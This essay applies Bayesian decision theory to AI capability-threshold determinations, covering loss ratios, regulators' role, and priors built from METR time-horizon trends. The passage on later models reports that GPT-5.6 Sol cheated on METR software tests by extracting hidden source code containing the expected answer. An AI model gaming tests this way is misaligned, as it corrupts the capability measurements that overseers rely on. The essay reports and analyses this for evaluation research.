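The ranges for $s$, $T$ and $S$ are guesses. The range for deaths covers Righetti's averages from the historical data. Most of these averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when Righetti excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. A few extreme cases, most of which have never happened, can therefore account for much of the loss.

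The range for $r$ comes from a later survey by the same institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The table assumes respondents would disagree by the same proportions about the effect of safeguards. At the bottom of that range, safeguards cost $500 million and prevent $310 million of harm, so the developer shouldn't adopt them even if it is certain the model has crossed the threshold.

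$L$ would be about 11,000 if every input took its most alarming value, while the least alarming values would make the safeguards cost about 800 times as much as the harm they prevent. Neither extreme is likely, because five separate guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction. Still, a developer could defend almost any cutoff by choosing inputs from the range of values that reasonable people hold.

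### Average the costs before dividing

A developer who is uncertain about $L$ can still set a cutoff. If the uncertainty about the costs is unrelated to the test results, expected loss depends only on the average of each cost, so the developer should average $H$ and $S$ separately and then divide. Averaging the loss ratios instead gives a different answer, which can be badly wrong.

Suppose $H$ is $18.6 billion and the safeguards are equally likely to cost $50 million or $5 billion. Their average cost is about $2.5 billion, so the cutoff is 14%. Averaging the two possible values of $L$, 371 and 2.7, gives 187 and would lower the cutoff to 0.5%. At that cutoff, the developer would accept a large chance of wasting $5 billion to avoid a much smaller expected harm.

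Averages also differ from the medians that forecasters usually report. Righetti estimated that AI able to coach people through laboratory work and attack planning would raise expected deaths from lone attackers from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody took precautions, an increase valued at about $100 billion a year. Both death estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and the 90% range for the higher one is 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, so that the true value is as likely to be ten times the median as a tenth of it, the average is about four times the median. The increase would then average roughly 50,000 deaths a year.

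With the same share, time and safeguard cost as before, and safeguards that removed the whole increase, the median gives a cutoff of 4.8% and the average gives 1.1%. The average is the right one to use for expected loss, but it depends more on the least certain part of the estimate, so anyone who publishes a loss ratio should show how the result changes without the extreme cases.

The experts have underestimated AI's progress and overestimated how much it would help novices. Most participants in the institute's first survey thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In the later survey, respondents predicted the result of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI models would finish the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with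 only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%.

After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is reasonable if most of the risk doesn't come from novices using 2025 models, but it also means even a large and expensive trial barely changed one of the inputs to $L$. The respondents said a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others, would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

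Other kinds of harm need separate estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave cybersecurity experts a baseline estimate of 25% for the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware against a large company. The experts thought the AI models of the time raised this to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks they were shown would raise it to 40–65%. Malware creation is one of six steps in the paper's model of an attack. To estimate $H$, a developer would also need the number of attackers, how often they try, their chances at the other steps and the damage from each successful attack.

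### Counting caution twice

A developer that fears missing a crossing can set a high loss ratio, but its evaluators may share the fear and round the probability up as well. Suppose the evaluators' honest estimate is 1% and the deciding committee's honest loss ratio is 20, which gives a cutoff of 4.8%. To be safe, the evaluators report 3% and the committee raises its ratio to 60, which lowers the cutoff to 1.6%. The developer therefore declares a crossing. Although nobody proposed it, the combined effect is the same as applying a loss ratio $L$ of about 184 to the honest estimate.

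Caution can also enter other inputs, as when an analyst uses the 95th percentile for deaths or reports the upper end of a confidence interval as though it were the estimate. Trying hard to get a model's best performance is different, because it corrects an underestimate.

The error is largest when a developer leaves out $r$ altogether. An epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would cost about $22 trillion at Righetti's value per life, and a developer might enter that full amount as the cost of a missed crossing. If safeguards cost $500 million, $L$ would then be almost 44,000. But most missed crossings would not lead to an epidemic. In the estimate above, a missed crossing has a 0.085% chance of leading to one because of the missing safeguards.

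Caution belongs in $L$, where other people can see it and argue about it. An evaluator who rounds up probabilities also makes the estimates harder to check, because other people can't judge the evaluator's accuracy from a record of exaggerated probabilities.

### The developer's ratio and society's

Kaivanto notes that losses from errors can be counted for one class of people, an organisation, a country or society as a whole. A developer that counts only its own losses will get a different $L$ from a government that counts everyone's.

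In the middle estimate, a missed crossing adds a 0.085% chance of an epidemic, which is an expected loss to society of $18.6 billion. The developer can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $300 billion and would lose everything after an epidemic, its expected loss is $255 million. If a false alarm would cost it $400 million in computing, delay and lost customers, a developer that considered only its own losses should never adopt the safeguards, even for a model that has certainly crossed the threshold. If it were worth $1 trillion, its cutoff would be 47%, compared with 2.7% for society.

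The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, would barely change this sum. A missed crossing would have to cost the developer about $15 billion on average to bring the selfish cutoff down to 2.7%. The people who run AI companies may care whether they cause an epidemic, but an outsider can't assume they care enough to close that gap.

Competition widens the gap between the developer's loss from a delay and society's. When customers leave for a rival, the developer loses the sales, but society loses only the difference between the two products. Kaivanto cites models of technology races in which teams underinvest in safety to improve their chances of winning. If investors expect the leading company to take most of the market, a few weeks' delay could look ruinous to the developer even though it does users little harm.

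The bias can also make a developer too cautious by society's standards, especially if it worries mainly about headlines. A researcher who gets a mistaken refusal loses more than the developer does, particularly if the researcher pays very little for the service. The developer may also be blamed for an attack that its model assisted, even if the attacker could have used a rival's model with the same result. Its private loss would then be large even though its share $s$, and so the loss to society, was small.

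### Can evaluators stay out of it?

Some inputs to $L$ are moral judgments. Someone has to decide what a death is worth, whether harm to people abroad counts equally, and how to treat users who are worse off because of refusals but have no say. If the declaration depends on those choices, an evaluator who reports that a model has crossed the threshold does not seem to be reporting a fact.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of all science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before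 they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in those terms.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis requires judging how serious an error would be, but he argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. That may be enough evidence to give the batch to pet monkeys but not to children. The hypothesis that the vaccine is free of live virus doesn't specify who will receive it, so the laboratory has no single seriousness of error to weigh.

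Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator who can't choose between 2% and 4% can report both. If the two seem equally likely, the expected loss is the same as at 3%. But evaluators eventually have to stop checking their estimate and report it, and the right time to stop depends on what is at stake.

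Whoever determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold must weigh the errors as Rudner said, because declaring a crossing means applying the promised safeguards. Jeffrey conceded a similar case, industrial quality control, where everyone knows which action depends on the result. An evaluation report can follow Jeffrey and give only the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, since different decisions may depend on it. A 3% probability might be low enough for a developer to let university biologists use the model but too high for it to publish the weights. A bare statement that the model has not crossed the threshold would be much less useful for both decisions.

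Heather Douglas disputes Jeffrey's position in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and other work. She argues that values can't be neatly kept out of science, because scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a probability, for instance when they pick a method or classify an ambiguous observation. Errors from those choices can have consequences, and scientists are as responsible as anyone else for considering those consequences. In her view, values may affect how much evidence scientists require but can't replace evidence, so scientists may not simply pick the answer they would like to be true.

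AI evaluations contain many such choices. Murray and colleagues, for example, excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. That seems fair, but in a workshop where only seven people answered every question, it could have changed the result. Suppose an evaluation result has a likelihood ratio of 2 if testers count a handful of borderline attempts as successes, and 1/2 if they don't. With a 10% prior, the posterior is 18% in the first case and 5% in the second. A loss ratio of 10 puts the cutoff at 9.1%, so the way testers classify those few attempts determines whether they declare the threshold crossed.

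The testers could report both posteriors and explain why they differ. This works for two or three disputed choices, but a large evaluation may contain dozens, and the testers will not notice all of them. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore still a useful aim, but Douglas's argument does refute the claim that a reported probability contains no value judgments.

### Losses that people refuse to trade

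Some people would refuse to weigh the two losses against each other. Kaivanto describes protected values, which people won't trade for any amount of something else. Someone who holds ecosystems sacred may think that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. A value like this makes $H$ infinite and the cutoff zero. The developer would then have to safeguard every model that had any chance of having crossed the threshold, and no test could clear one. Someone who felt the same way about free access to knowledge would make $S$ infinite and never declare a crossing. If a committee included both people, the ratio would be undefined.

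Kaivanto excludes infinite losses from his method because they conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. That won't persuade anyone who considers a death an infinite loss. A better reply is that a false alarm and a missed crossing can often both lead to deaths. A person who refuses to trade lives for money still has to consider the deaths that could result when classifiers block a vaccine researcher's work. Comparing the deaths from each error gives a finite ratio without putting a price on a life, though it leaves out losses other than deaths.

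Another possibility is to set a limit on risk and leave the costs of safeguards out of the formula. Suppose a government bars each developer from adding more than 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. In the middle estimate, a missed crossing adds 0.17 points a year, so the developer must act when the probability of a crossing exceeds 0.01/0.17, or 5.9%. This is equivalent to a loss ratio of 16. The government has still weighed risk against cost, since it could have picked a stricter limit at a higher cost, but people who won't put a price on lives may find a risk limit easier to discuss.

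Kaivanto also raises the familiar objection that general-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to estimate the loss from each error. Some users follow instructions, some misuse a model through carelessness, and some mean harm. Criminals can also take over a careless user's account or combine several AI tools in ways no developer foresaw. He adds that opposing interest groups will contest any estimate.

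A developer can measure part of the loss from a false alarm without listing every use of the model. Classifiers for biological weapons affect only the requests they block, apart from their computing cost, so the developer can sample those requests and ask what the legitimate users lost. The loss from delay is harder to measure because delay affects every use at once. In the table, the guesses for $S$ put the cutoff anywhere from 0.27% to 27%. A developer with a posterior of 40% or 0.1% would make the same decision under all of those guesses, but one with a posterior of 3% would not, and hard determinations are likely to have posteriors between the lowest and highest cutoffs.

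### Who should choose the ratio, and when

In criminal trials, a forensic scientist presents evidence and the law sets the standard of proof. Kaivanto cites estimates that "beyond a reasonable doubt" corresponds to a probability of guilt above 99%, a threshold that treats a wrongful conviction as at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Evaluators could similarly report a posterior and leave another body to choose $L$. As Kaivanto says, fully Bayesian scientists and policymakers would share one posterior and combine it with different losses.

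Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators already do this in their field, treating an annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, so a limit can also reflect who bears the risk.

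Whoever sets an AI limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They don't want a risk threshold to be the sole basis for a decision. A Bayesian rule with a fixed $L$ goes further than they recommend, and a regulator that adopted one would need a way to depart from it and explain why.

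A regulator would be a better judge than the developer of what the public should tolerate, since the developer profits from one of the two mistakes. But the regulator would depend on the developer for information about the cost of safeguards. Its own interests would also give it a different loss ratio from the public's, because the public is more likely to blame it for an epidemic than for research that never happened. Outsiders also have to trust the evaluators. Kaivanto points out that if people think the tests are worthless, each side will fall back on its own view of the losses, and they will disagree as much as before.

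Choosing $L$ before seeing the results prevents a developer from picking whichever value gives the decision it wants. With a posterior of 3%, for example, it could pick 30 and carry on, or pick 40 and declare. Koessler and colleagues argue that preset risk thresholds likewise discourage motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but they warn that such thresholds may encourage people to produce artificially low risk estimates. An evaluator who knows that the cutoff is 2.7% can see that an estimate of 2.5% would be convenient. The evaluator therefore also has to commit to a method beforehand, including how to score borderline attempts.

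A fixed number can also go out of date. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the developer's share $s$ may fall from 20% to 2%, which lowers $H$ and raises the cutoff from 2.7% to 27%. A developer could reasonably change its ratio for this reason, but it could also use a rival's release as an excuse to raise the cutoff. It would do better to publish the formula and its inputs in advance and to state what evidence would change each input. Outsiders could then see which input had changed, though they might still disagree with the developer about whether the rival's model was equally capable.

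A developer that can't agree on $L$ internally can still publish the break-even ratio from the last section. For example, if it doesn't declare when its posterior probability of a crossing is 3%, the ratio is about 32, and readers could compare that with their own view of $L$. The developer wouldn't have to put a price on a life, but it would have to publish its posterior.

The break-even ratio is only a bound on the developer's loss ratio, and sometimes a very loose one. A developer that declares at a posterior of 60% reveals only that its loss ratio is above 0.67, which almost everybody would accept. The bound is most informative in close cases, when a small error in the posterior also matters most. If the correct posterior was 6% rather than 3%, the break-even ratio was about 16, and many readers who accepted 32 as reasonable might have objected.

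**Comparing decisions.** An auditor can combine the bounds from several determinations to see if any single ratio fits them all. Take three invented examples from one developer:

| Model | Posterior | Decision | Implied loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | Declared | above 24 |
| B | 10% | Not declared | below 9 |
| C | 60% | Declared | above 0.67 |

The decision on A implies a ratio above 24 and the decision on B implies one below 9, so the developer can't have used the same ratio for both. There may be an innocent explanation, such as B's threshold concerning a less deadly harm or its safeguards being more expensive. The auditor should ask what difference in $H$ or $S$ accounts for the gap, and check whether the developer recorded it before the decision. A ratio that drops whenever a release is commercially important would be a bad sign.

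Such a comparison needs more data than auditors are likely to have. A developer makes only a few close determinations a year, and when it doesn't publish the posterior, as Anthropic didn't for its May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4, auditors can't do the calculation without making assumptions about the prior and the tests. Consistency is also a weak standard, because a developer that always treated a missed crossing as half as bad as a false alarm would pass every audit.

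## Choosing and defending a prior

Most of the examples so far used a round prior, such as 10% or 20%, without justification. In a real determination, people will ask where the prior came from. A developer can usually start from its previous model, which it has already tested.

### From the last model to the next

Take the posterior distribution for the previous model's capability, add the gain expected from a new generation, and widen the result because that gain is uncertain. Suppose the old posterior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the gain is normal with mean $g$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If the two errors are independent, the prior for the new model is

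$$\theta_{\text{new}} \sim N(m+g,\; s^2+\tau^2)$$

and the prior probability that the model is above a threshold $t$ is

$$\pi = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m+g-t}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The method works best on a scale where models improve at a fairly steady rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has such a scale for software tasks, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long a model can work unattended, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

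Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so doublings are a convenient unit for measuring gains. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. METR's data gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Suppose a developer had set a hypothetical capability threshold of 16 hours and was about to test a model released 73 days after Opus 4.5. Sixteen hours is 1.58 doublings above 320 minutes, and the 131-day trend predicts a gain of 0.56 doublings. The developer could base $\tau$ on how far earlier models strayed from the trend. The gains from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, from o3 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 differed from it by about +0.6, 0 and −0.3 doublings, so a typical miss was 0.4. Because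 METR fitted the trend to those same models, a new model is likely to miss by more, so 0.5 is a reasonable value for $\tau$.

The prior is then centred on 7.9 hours, with an 8% probability that the model is above the threshold. Other reasonable choices give quite different answers:

| Doubling time | Uncertainty in the gain, $\tau$ | Centre of the prior | Probability above 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
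| 131 days | 0 | 7.9 hours | 3% |
| 131 days | 0.5 doublings | 7.9 hours | 8% |
| 131 days | 1 doubling | 7.9 hours | 18% |
| 89 days | 0.5 doublings | 9.4 hours | 15% |
| 196 days | 0.5 doublings | 6.9 hours | 5% |

At a loss ratio of 10, the cutoff is 9.1%, so two of these five priors would lead the developer to declare a crossing before running a test. The choice of $\tau$ matters more here than the choice of trend. A prior that is too narrow keeps the probability of a crossing low whenever its centre is below the threshold, so an auditor should check the width at least as carefully as the centre.

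### Checking the trend against later models

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. The trend with an 89-day doubling time predicted a time horizon of about 9.4 hours, and the trend with a 196-day doubling time predicted about 6.9 hours. METR estimated 12 hours, higher than either prediction.

The faster trend was closer, but this is very weak evidence for it. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. Given the error in both models' estimates, a measurement of 12 hours is only about 1.25 times as probable under the 89-day trend as under the 196-day trend. Someone who had thought the two trends equally likely should now give the faster one a probability of 56%.

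On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The 320-minute figure is from before the correction and the 12-hour figure is from after it. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the two predictions fall to 7.6 and 5.5 hours, and both were less accurate than they seemed.

Other reasonable ways of estimating the horizon would make the slow trend look right. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, mainly because the model did so well on a few public research-engineering problems. Most other models' estimates change by only 5–10%. Adjusting instead for errors in the estimated task lengths gives about 7 hours 38 minutes, and making both changes gives 5 hours 20 minutes.

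Later models were even harder to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated its cheating. METR (2026) found that in one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's capability.

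In November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If a work week is 40 hours, we can check the trends over a longer period:

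| Starting point | 89-day trend | 131-day trend | 196-day trend | Reported for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 210 days earlier | 62 hours | 37 hours | 25 hours | about 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 283 days earlier | 49 hours | 24 hours | 15 hours | about 40 hours |

The 131-day trend is most accurate when it starts from Opus 4.6, and the 89-day trend when it starts from Opus 4.5. The Astra figure is rounded, second-hand and from a different set of tasks, so it can't show which trend is right. But five of the six predictions were within a factor of two. A developer can use predictions that accurate as a prior if it allows for errors of that size, but they are far too inaccurate to replace a test when a model is near the threshold.

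The trend also covers only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a developer's threshold concerns automating AI research, its prior would therefore be too high if it assumed that judgment was improving as fast as coding.

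### How much to borrow

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they run a trial with few control patients and want to use the control group from an older trial. The old patients are informative, but they may differ from the new ones. One solution is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data $D_0$ to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto p(D_0 \mid \theta)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

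Here $\pi_0$ is the prior from before the old trial. Setting $a_0$ to 1 gives old results the same weight as new ones, and setting it to 0 ignores them. When the results are successes and failures, each old result counts as a fraction $a_0$ of a new one.

Suppose an old model succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts at a dangerous task, and a new one succeeded in 6 of 20. With a uniform initial prior, the new model's estimated success rate is 14% if the old results get full weight, 21% if they are down-weighted by $a_0 = 0.2$, and 32% if they are ignored.

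The low estimates show why developers can't use the method unchanged. Medical statisticians expect new control patients to respond much like the old ones, but developers expect a new model to be better than its predecessor. The power prior makes the old result less certain without moving its centre, so it pulls the estimate towards the old model's capability. A developer should first add the expected gain to that centre. For the normal prior above, discounting then has the same effect as $\tau$. Widening $s$ from 0.54 to 0.74 doublings is equivalent to an $a_0$ of about 0.54.

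The robust mixture prior gives the old data a weight $w$ and leaves the rest for the possibility that they are misleading:

$$\pi(\theta) = w\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

After a new result $x$, the weight on the old data becomes

$$w' = \frac{w\,f_{\text{old}}(x)}{w\,f_{\text{old}}(x) + (1-w)\,f_{\text{vague}}(x)}$$

where each $f$ is the probability density that the component had assigned to $x$. A surprising result therefore reduces the influence of the old data automatically.

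Suppose the developer gives 80% weight to the 7.9-hour prior and 20% to a vague one with the same centre and a standard deviation of two doublings. The prior probability of exceeding 16 hours rises from 8% to 13%. If a test then gives 60 hours, with a standard error of half a doubling, the 7.9-hour prior alone would pull the estimate down to about 32 hours. With the mixture, the weight on the 7.9-hour prior falls from 80% to 10%, and the estimate is about 50 hours.

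A mixture prior with a vague component is the best protection against a new training method that breaks the trend, because such a break produces results that would have seemed nearly impossible based on the old data. But the mixture can adjust only after a test, and only if the test is hard enough to register the jump. Until then, its protection depends on the weight and width of the vague component, which are both judgment calls.

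**A prior from public results.** Developers can also borrow from other companies' models. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered a competition to predict how AI systems would do on benchmarks after seeing at most 31 of their answers. They used about 17.7 million public responses to set the mean $m$ of a Beta prior, a standard distribution for success rates, and gave it the weight of only two observations. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the predicted success rate is

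$$\hat{p} = \frac{2m+s}{2+n}$$

The prior carries only 6% of the weight after 31 attempts, but 29% after five, which is closer to the number of attempts an expensive laboratory study might provide.

On a panel of 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, a prior mean of 0.5 for every pair did very slightly better on average than means taken from the millions of public responses. Giving the public data the weight of 32 observations made the predictions clearly worse. For 46 of the pairs, the researchers had no usable record of the model on other benchmarks and used an overall average instead, so a developer with its own previous model would face an easier test.

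A weak prior on a success rate can still strongly favor a crossing. The prior of Ergun and colleagues is uniform when its mean is 0.5, so every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If a developer defines a crossing as a success rate above 5%, that prior makes a crossing 95% probable before the first attempt.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much a driverless car's record should count after a software update. In its example, the first version needs 69 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The updated version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the first, 19 million more if the assessor is 99% confident, and 170 million more if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is higher than the first version's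 69 million because the assessor had strong separate reasons to trust the first version's design, but has only the comparison between versions as a reason to trust the second.

Developers could similarly argue that a minor update is no more capable than a model they have already cleared. The self-driving car example suggests that even a small doubt about that claim requires a lot of new testing. Zhao and colleagues also argue against basing safety claims on trends in how often human drivers take over, though they consider those trends useful for planning. Likewise, time-horizon trends can help a developer set a prior and schedule tests, but they shouldn't determine whether the developer declares a threshold crossed.

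### Counting the same evidence twice

A developer begins with a prior of 20% and lowers it to 3% after learning that its new model got a clear result on the invented test from the first section. Its evaluators later enter the same result as test evidence, which lowers the probability to 0.4%. At a loss ratio of 100 the cutoff is 0.99%, so the developer should declare the threshold crossed at 3%, but counting the result twice leads it to hold off.

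A developer can accidentally count the same test results twice, once in the prior and again in the update. This can happen when it bases its prior on a capability index that includes one of its own threshold tests, or when it asks staff for a forecast after they have seen early scores. The simplest precaution is to write down the prior, with a list of the data behind it, before anyone runs a benchmark on the new model.

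Even careful separation can be incomplete. When Ergun and colleagues tested their method, they excluded every benchmark in the same family as the one they were predicting and removed public items whose text exactly matched an item in the test panel. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee independence, since paraphrased or translated questions could remain.

### Clearing a model before any test

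Without a test, the developer should declare the threshold crossed only if the prior odds exceed $1/L$. At a loss ratio of 36, the last section's middle estimate for biological weapons, the cutoff is a probability of 2.7%. A developer with a prior of 2% would therefore clear the model without a test, but would declare the threshold crossed if the hypothetical test flagged the model. With a prior of 0.5%, a flag raises the probability only to 2.2%, so the developer would clear the model whatever the result.

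Sometimes this is right. Nobody needs a laboratory trial to decide that a small translation model can't help people make a pathogen.

Clearance based on the prior alone should expire, though, because capability gains accumulate between tests. Suppose a developer last tested a model that was three doublings below a threshold, with the same uncertainty and expected gain as in the 131-day example. The probability of crossing the threshold is 0.05% for the next generation, 1.7% for the second and 9.8% for the third. At a loss ratio of 36, the developer could skip testing for two generations but would have to test the third or declare the threshold crossed.

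A developer could overlook accumulated uncertainty by treating each clearance as a measurement. If it records the first untested model as "not crossed" and sets the next prior from that verdict, it discards that uncertainty. An auditor can check by asking when the developer last ran a test whose result could have changed the decision.

### Who picks the prior?

A developer usually loses money by declaring a threshold crossed, so it has a reason to prefer a low prior. Lowering the prior from 20% to 3% has the same effect on the posterior as a negative result on the hypothetical test, and it requires no testing. Other people can check a test score by rerunning the test, but they can't check a prior that way.

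Dropping priors would not remove the need for judgment, because even a 5% significance test implies a prior for any given loss ratio. But this doesn't help outsiders decide whether to believe a developer's prior of 2%.

Medical statisticians sometimes report a trial's result under two priors, a sceptical one representing someone who doubts that the treatment works and an optimistic one representing an enthusiast. The trial is persuasive if it would convince the sceptic. In a threshold decision, the evidence that a model is safe should convince someone who began by thinking it was probably dangerous.

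Suppose the loss ratio is 36, which puts the cutoff for declaring at 2.7%, and the hypothetical test comes back negative. An optimist with a prior of 5% ends up at 0.7%, and a sceptic with a prior of 15% ends up at 2.2%, so neither would want the developer to declare the threshold crossed. A sceptic who started at 30% would end up at 5.1% and would still want the developer to declare. A developer that writes the sceptical prior itself will be tempted to choose 15%, so that prior should come from real critics, preferably before the test.

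A developer can avoid choosing representative critics by reporting the prior at which the decision flips:

$$\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} = \frac{1}{L \times \text{likelihood ratio}}$$

$\pi^*$ is 18% after a clear result and 0.6% after a flag. Anyone whose prior is between those two numbers should follow the test, and readers only have to decide whether their prior is above or below the relevant number. These two values are probably the most useful thing for a developer to publish, because they take one line and don't depend on the developer's own prior.

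How much this helps depends on the test. If a clear result had a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and a flag had one of 1.25, the result would change the decision only for people with priors between 2.2% and 3.4%. Anthropic's quick biology tests may be about this weak. Arguments over the prior will matter most for models tested this way, and no method of reporting the prior can make up for an uninformative test.

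### Using a range of priors

An assessor who can't justify a single prior can use a set of them and calculate a posterior from each. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HIP-LLM, which estimates how reliably a language model completes tasks. The method uses results from each group of tasks to inform its estimates for related groups, and it returns a band of posterior distributions. The band is wide when there are too few data to outweigh the differences between the priors.

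They introduce the idea with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A single Beta prior with both parameters equal to 2 gives a posterior mean of 0.36. If each parameter can be anything from 1 to 3, the posterior mean can be anything from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most extreme priors in the set.)

It is hard to choose a set of priors that matches vague beliefs. In one of the researchers' examples, an assessor thinks a model's reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers represent this by letting one parameter range from 8 to 18 and another from 2 to 4, where the expected reliability is the first divided by their sum. But those ranges allow 8 and 4, which give 0.67, so the set contains priors that the assessor would reject, and the band is wider than the assessor's beliefs justify. A developer could make the opposite mistake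 and choose ranges so narrow that the set excludes its critics' priors.

HIP-LLM also assumes that the model starts each task afresh and that the tasks resemble real use. A determined attacker who works on one problem over many sessions breaks both assumptions. Using a set of priors doesn't require either assumption, and a developer could do so with the time-horizon prior by calculating every row of that table.

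### Planning for the worst prior

Safety engineers use conservative Bayesian inference to assess systems such as nuclear protection software. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. A conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, even with the worst prior consistent with that belief. One who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

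A developer could use the same calculation for a capability threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crossing means a success rate above 5% at a dangerous task, and that the developer can defend 90% confidence that its model's rate is at most 0.5%. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.5% and the other 10% just above 5%, because those are the values that a test has most trouble telling apart. After $n$ failed attempts, the odds against a crossing are at least

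$$9 \times \left(\frac{0.995}{0.95}\right)^n$$

At a loss ratio of 36, the developer can clear the model once the odds that it is below the threshold reach 36 to 1, which takes 30 failed attempts in a row. Starting at 50% confidence would raise that number to 78, and a uniform prior would raise it to 70.

If the model succeeds even once, no number of later failures can show that it is below the threshold. The developer claimed only to be 90% sure that the success rate was at most 0.5%, and after a success, the worst prior consistent with that claim puts the whole 90% at a rate of exactly zero. The success rules out zero, so only the dangerous possibility is left. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by also setting a lower limit on the failure rate. A developer would need to defend a similar claim about the success rate, such as that no model of this kind has a rate below one in 10,000.

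Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the same problem in a more general setting. In their examples where a uniform prior requires 4,602 successful runs of a piece of software, the conservative method requires between about 39,000 and 52,000. Few developers could run ten times as many laboratory trials, although that increase might be feasible for automated tests.

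No single prior is worst for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one question, such as whether a failure rate is below a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the average failure rate. A developer whose losses grow with how far a model exceeds the threshold therefore can't reuse a worst-case prior derived for the probability of a crossing.

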